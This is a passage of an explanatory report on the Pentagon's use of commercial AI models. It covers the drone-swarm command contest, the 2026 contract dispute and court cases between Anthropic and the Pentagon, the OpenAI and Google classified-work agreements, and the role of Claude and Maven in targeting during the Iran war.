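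Even if an LLM only translates commands, its errors can also affect every later step, because those steps rely on the translation. Suppose a commander orders drones to attack the vehicles north of a bridge and spare those to the south. If the model omits the restriction, it changes the set of targets without analyzing any images, and the drones may then carry out the wrong instruction exactly as given.

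A commander who hears the instruction read back could catch the error if there is time to listen. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why, but he also wanted to operate "at increased speed and tempo". Read-backs become less useful as orders come faster. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns more generally that AI errors can cascade until a system mistakes civilians for targets, even with humans in the loop.

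Even an error-free translator would be part of a system built to attack. In the launch announcement, Michael Dodd, a senior DIU official, said the layer between human and machine would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". OpenAI was to help supply that layer. Dodd's remark supports Lucy Suchman's 2024 argument that command and control are part of how a weapon works.

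When OpenAI began working with Anduril on defences against drones in December 2024, employees questioned whether its technology could remain limited to defensive uses, according to a Washington Post report that The Decoder summarises. Management replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems. OpenAI could not say the same of the Pentagon's contest, whose later phases included attacks.

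Anthropic's justification depended on a person being able to stop the swarm, which requires a working connection. The contest guidance assumed that connections would sometimes fail. When they do, the drones' behaviour depends on earlier orders and their own software. The software could return the drones to base whenever they lost contact, but an enemy could then defeat the swarm by jamming the signal. Anthropic's condition was therefore harder to meet in combat than in a test with good communications.

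It can also be hard to tell who chose a target. In a Pentagon experiment on 8 January, apparently related to the contest, one drone led three expendable ones in an attack on three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be true if the operator marked the tanks and the lead drone then located them again, but someone who saw only the video would conclude that the drone had chosen them.

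OpenAI's limit is therefore a real restriction on what its model does, but a much weaker one on what the company helps to build. It addresses the fear that an unreliable model will pick targets, but not the objection Google's employees raised in 2018, when they refused to help with lethal operations even if someone else fired the weapons.

### No announced result

The six-month contest began in February 2026 and should have ended around August. As of early December, neither the organisers nor the companies appear to have announced a winner, and it is not publicly known whether any entrant reached the "launch to termination" phase.

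*NODA AI's Phil Duong On Building Mission Command For Autonomous Forces* (Forisha, 2026), published on 18 August, contains one possible clue. It credits the start-up NODA AI with a $100 million Pentagon award "to scale mission command for autonomous forces". NODA AI makes software that coordinates vehicles from different manufacturers. In Pulse 2.0's *NODA AI*, Duong, its chief executive, compares the vehicles to chess pieces and the software to the player, a far larger role than translation. The amount, date and subject all fit the contest, but Forisha does not mention it. DIU had also expected to divide up to $100 million among several companies, so a single award of that size may well be a separate contract.

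The Pentagon remained interested in such software. In April it asked Congress to raise DAWG's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported. The following month Defense One (2026) described DAWG as working inside private technology companies and running live tests of "orchestration tools for autonomy", and said anxiety was growing in Congress about the Pentagon's basic policy on AI weapons.

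In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one headquarters. Its commander would need software that can direct many types of drone, which the contest was meant to produce. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's first operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Owen West took leave as DIU's director to lead the project. Vincent's article does not mention the contest, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether the command will use any of the entrants' software.

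## Classified networks, the Iran war and the dispute with Anthropic, 2026

By early 2026 all four frontier AI companies had agreements with the Pentagon. The argument had shifted from whether they should serve the military to who sets the limits on how it uses their models. It reached a crisis over classified networks, the closed government systems for secret information that Manson described to Hendrix as "where the US military fights its wars".

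Anthropic moved onto classified networks before its rivals. According to CSIS, Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to those networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the software that connects the Maven Smart System to LLMs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, later admitted that the department had come to depend on a single AI supplier for this work.

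In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". This account comes from a later appeals court opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the new terms.

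### Anthropic's two red lines

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed how much military work Anthropic already did, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he asked for two exceptions.

The first was fully autonomous weapons. Amodei thought that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. He also thought such weapons needed oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. This red line therefore depends on the state of the technology, so Anthropic could drop it later without contradicting itself.

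His objection to mass domestic surveillance was about what the law allows. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but AI can combine millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law does not address this concern, because these purchases are legal.

Earlier on 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department had no interest in either use but wanted the technology for "all lawful purposes", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The department held that the law and its own policy on autonomous weapons were enough. There is a reasonable case for this, since elected officials, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for how the country fights. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the department.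 But if the Pentagon had no interest in either use, the exceptions would have restricted it little in practice, so it probably objected mainly to the principle of letting a supplier impose them.

Manson told Bateman that the two sides seem to have come close to a deal, and that the talks depended to some extent on the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's standard for human judgment. A company that accepts this wording lets the department decide how much judgment is enough. Anthropic said the last contract language it received made "virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune (2026).

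### The order of 27 February

Besides cancelling the contract, officials had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. They had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that officials were treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second.

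When the deadline passed on 27 February, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave military contractors six months to stop working with it. Manson (2026) reported in *War Games* that President Donald Trump also told all federal agencies to stop, and called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. According to Amodei, the government had never applied this label to an American company.

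### OpenAI's agreement of the same day

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company claimed its deal had more safeguards than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. But the contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", a principle Anthropic had refused to accept.

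OpenAI relies partly on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters it controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee their use. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its signal, but a drone with a working connection could take instructions from a data centre.

The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. It might well have allowed monitoring through purchased records, the example Amodei gave. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon closed much of this gap by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, which explicitly covers commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said it had told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation, and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the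 same terms.

xAI accepted similar terms for classified systems, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Fortune (2026). The wording of xAI's agreement does not appear to be public.

### Google's agreement and the staff letter

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), which quotes the letter. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed, told Bloomberg that management mostly asked staff to trust it to sign good contracts. She said supplying AI agents on such terms was like handing over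 a powerful tool while "giving up on any kind of control on its usage", according to The Next Web.

Google signed at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company did not give way as it had in 2018, and told employees that it "proudly" works with the military. It could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that Anthropic's refusal had led to a government ban.

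Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract, but the known wording comes from a report in The Information. Reuters could not verify that report, according to The Jerusalem Post. Under the reported terms, Google must adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to PYMNTS, and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

### What each wording would permit

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Who applies the limit |
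|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the Pentagon rejected these terms) | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | Anthropic, through its contract |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", even with purchased data | The Pentagon, under current law and policy; OpenAI can filter requests and end the contract |
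| Google (as reported) | Not to be used "without appropriate human oversight and control" | The same clause covers "domestic mass surveillance" | The Pentagon; Google has no veto |

Suppose again that a commander sends drones into a stretch of sea to attack any enemy warship. Anthropic's terms would bar Claude from running them. OpenAI's contract bars its models only where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the commander's choice of area and type of target counts as enough judgment under that policy, the contract itself would not prevent the operation, though the restriction to the cloud might. Google's clause, unlike OpenAI's, mentions target selection, but it permits the attack if the oversight is "appropriate". Its "should not" is also weaker than OpenAI's "will not".

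If an agency bought the location records of everyone in a city and asked a model to profile each resident, it would violate Anthropic's terms and, since the March amendment, OpenAI's. OpenAI's agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a separate contract. Google's terms are ambiguous. If the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" apply to surveillance as well as weapons, the agency could go ahead under human supervision, as long as the work was lawful.

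OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so the Pentagon could not weaken the protections later by rewriting its rules. This is stronger than a promise only to obey the law, but it does not help where the rules were already permissive, as Amodei argued they were on purchased data.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's order. On 5 March Bloomberg published Manson's story on AI in the campaign. People familiar with the operations told her anonymously that the military was using the Maven Smart System and that Claude was among the LLMs installed on it. They said Claude was working well and had become central to the campaign. Manson acknowledged that The Washington Post had already reported the use of both systems.

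Central Command confirmed less. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson on the record that it used "a variety of AI tools" to screen incoming data and generate points of interest. He said the tools did not make targeting decisions, and he declined to name them or their suppliers. Admiral Brad Cooper, its commander, said American forces had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials later acknowledged Maven's role in identifying targets and choosing weapons.

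In May, Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before LLMs and 5,000 with them. CSIS traces the fivefold gain to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency whom she quotes in her book. The gain is an estimate of capacity, and the published strike counts do not confirm it. The number of targets hit on the first day was no higher than the capacity she gives for Maven without LLMs. The military had hit about 6,000 targets after ten days and more than 12,000 by early April, or roughly 300 a day over the whole period. Manson told Hendrix that the pace of the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

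Manson distinguishes the role of LLMs from that of computer vision, which still finds objects in images. A former technology chief for Maven told her that LLMs can look for patterns in thousands of these detections and help analysts work out what an enemy intends. In the Texas Public Radio interview *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, she said that Maven can also suggest courses of action, including which weapon to use on a target and in what order to strike.

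Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other components and simplifies the operator's work without directly recommending targets. Maven combined data and assessed bomb damage before LLMs existed. This account is compatible with what Manson's sources told her, since people can come to depend on a tool even if the system could run without it.

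Manson's finding that software was replacing people at three of six decision points dates from 2023 and 2024, before Claude was used in this war. She gave Hendrix the numbers without naming the points, but she told GZERO Media that AI was speeding up the "find and fix" stages, in which the military locates a target before anyone authorises a strike. It is not publicly known whether LLMs have since taken over more of the six points.

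The speed may have made checking harder. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Defense One, the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One blames a targeting process that moved faster than the checks on it. This is plausible, but planners working slowly from the same outdated records could have made the same mistake. Manson wrote on 5 March that there was no indication whether AI had played a role.

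Neal Pollard, a former intelligence officer, argues in his Cipher Brief review, *Guns Don’t Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, that Manson's book "risks overstating the novelty" of AI warfare. He considers the use of technology to kill more efficiently to be as old as the club. The strike figures give him some support. Cooper called the opening assault nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, which is a large increase but not proof of a new kind of war. Pollard also concedes that Maven is unsettling in a way that mere efficiency doesn't capture, because when software produces targets at industrial speed, the person in the loop may end up only validating its work. Manson similarly warns that the military is losing its ability to cross-check.

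### What a supplier can see

Manson learned from Project Maven that suppliers never have a full view of how the military uses their tools on classified networks and have to trust it to be a good custodian. She considers it an open question how much Anthropic could see of Claude's work, given how early and eagerly the company had entered those networks. A company that writes red lines into its contract may therefore never learn that the customer has crossed them.

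OpenAI claims its filters and cleared staff will let it verify compliance independently. These checks should catch some abuses, because the company can examine requests as they arrive. But a request to rank a list of coordinates may look the same in an exercise as before an attack. The staff would need to know how the answer is used, and OpenAI has not explained how much of that the Pentagon will show them.

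### Principle and politics

Manson treats the dispute as partly about principle and partly about politics, and does not claim to know how much each mattered. She notes that Amodei supported Kamala Harris, that many of Anthropic's national security staff came from the Biden administration, and that Trump and his officials attacked the company as left-wing. As for principle, she thinks a company could reasonably worry that the word "appropriate" would draw it into work it opposed.

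The Pentagon reached its deal with OpenAI on the day it punished Anthropic, although both companies had the same two red lines. But OpenAI had tied its limit on weapons to existing law and policy, which left the Pentagon with more discretion, so the deal does not necessarily show that politics decided the matter. The designation is harder to explain as a matter of principle. Amodei had acknowledged the department's right to choose another supplier and had offered to help with the transition, and the Pentagon could have accepted that offer.

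The dispute also shows how much the companies' objections have narrowed since 2018. Google's staff had refused any part in "the business of war", whereas Amodei supports lethal operations that respect his two limits, and Anthropic bid in the drone contest. Manson told The Wire China that today's dissent is "a different shade". Bateman, her interviewer, called Anthropic's red line "much, much narrower" than Google's. Manson doubts that Anthropic's stand will slow the development of autonomous weapons, because other companies are willing to do the work.

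### The courts and the move away from Claude

The Pentagon spent the summer replacing Claude. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, where Google's Gemini had been available since December 2025. The dispute with Anthropic had stopped a plan to add Claude to the portal. GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

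The classified work moved separately, and on 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of it had left Anthropic's models. He said Maven had switched months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster than either rival. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success, but his remarks indicate that OpenAI's technology was inside the military's main targeting platform less than three years after the company deleted its ban on "military and warfare". OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons does not prevent this, because in Maven a person still makes the final decision to strike.

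Anthropic had meanwhile gone to court. The Pentagon had designated it under two different laws, which led to two cases with opposite results. Vincent reported that a federal judge in California ruled in late August that the designation and the government's other actions against the company were "illegal and baseless".

The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. In the majority opinion, which Bot Mutiny quotes, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk. Judge Henderson dissented.

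On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It adds that the ruling conflicts with the California decision, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December.

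To give Congress more say, senators from both parties have proposed a bill that would require new reporting on the commercial AI models the Pentagon uses and create guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The guidance would be voluntary, so it would not make either of Anthropic's red lines binding on the military.
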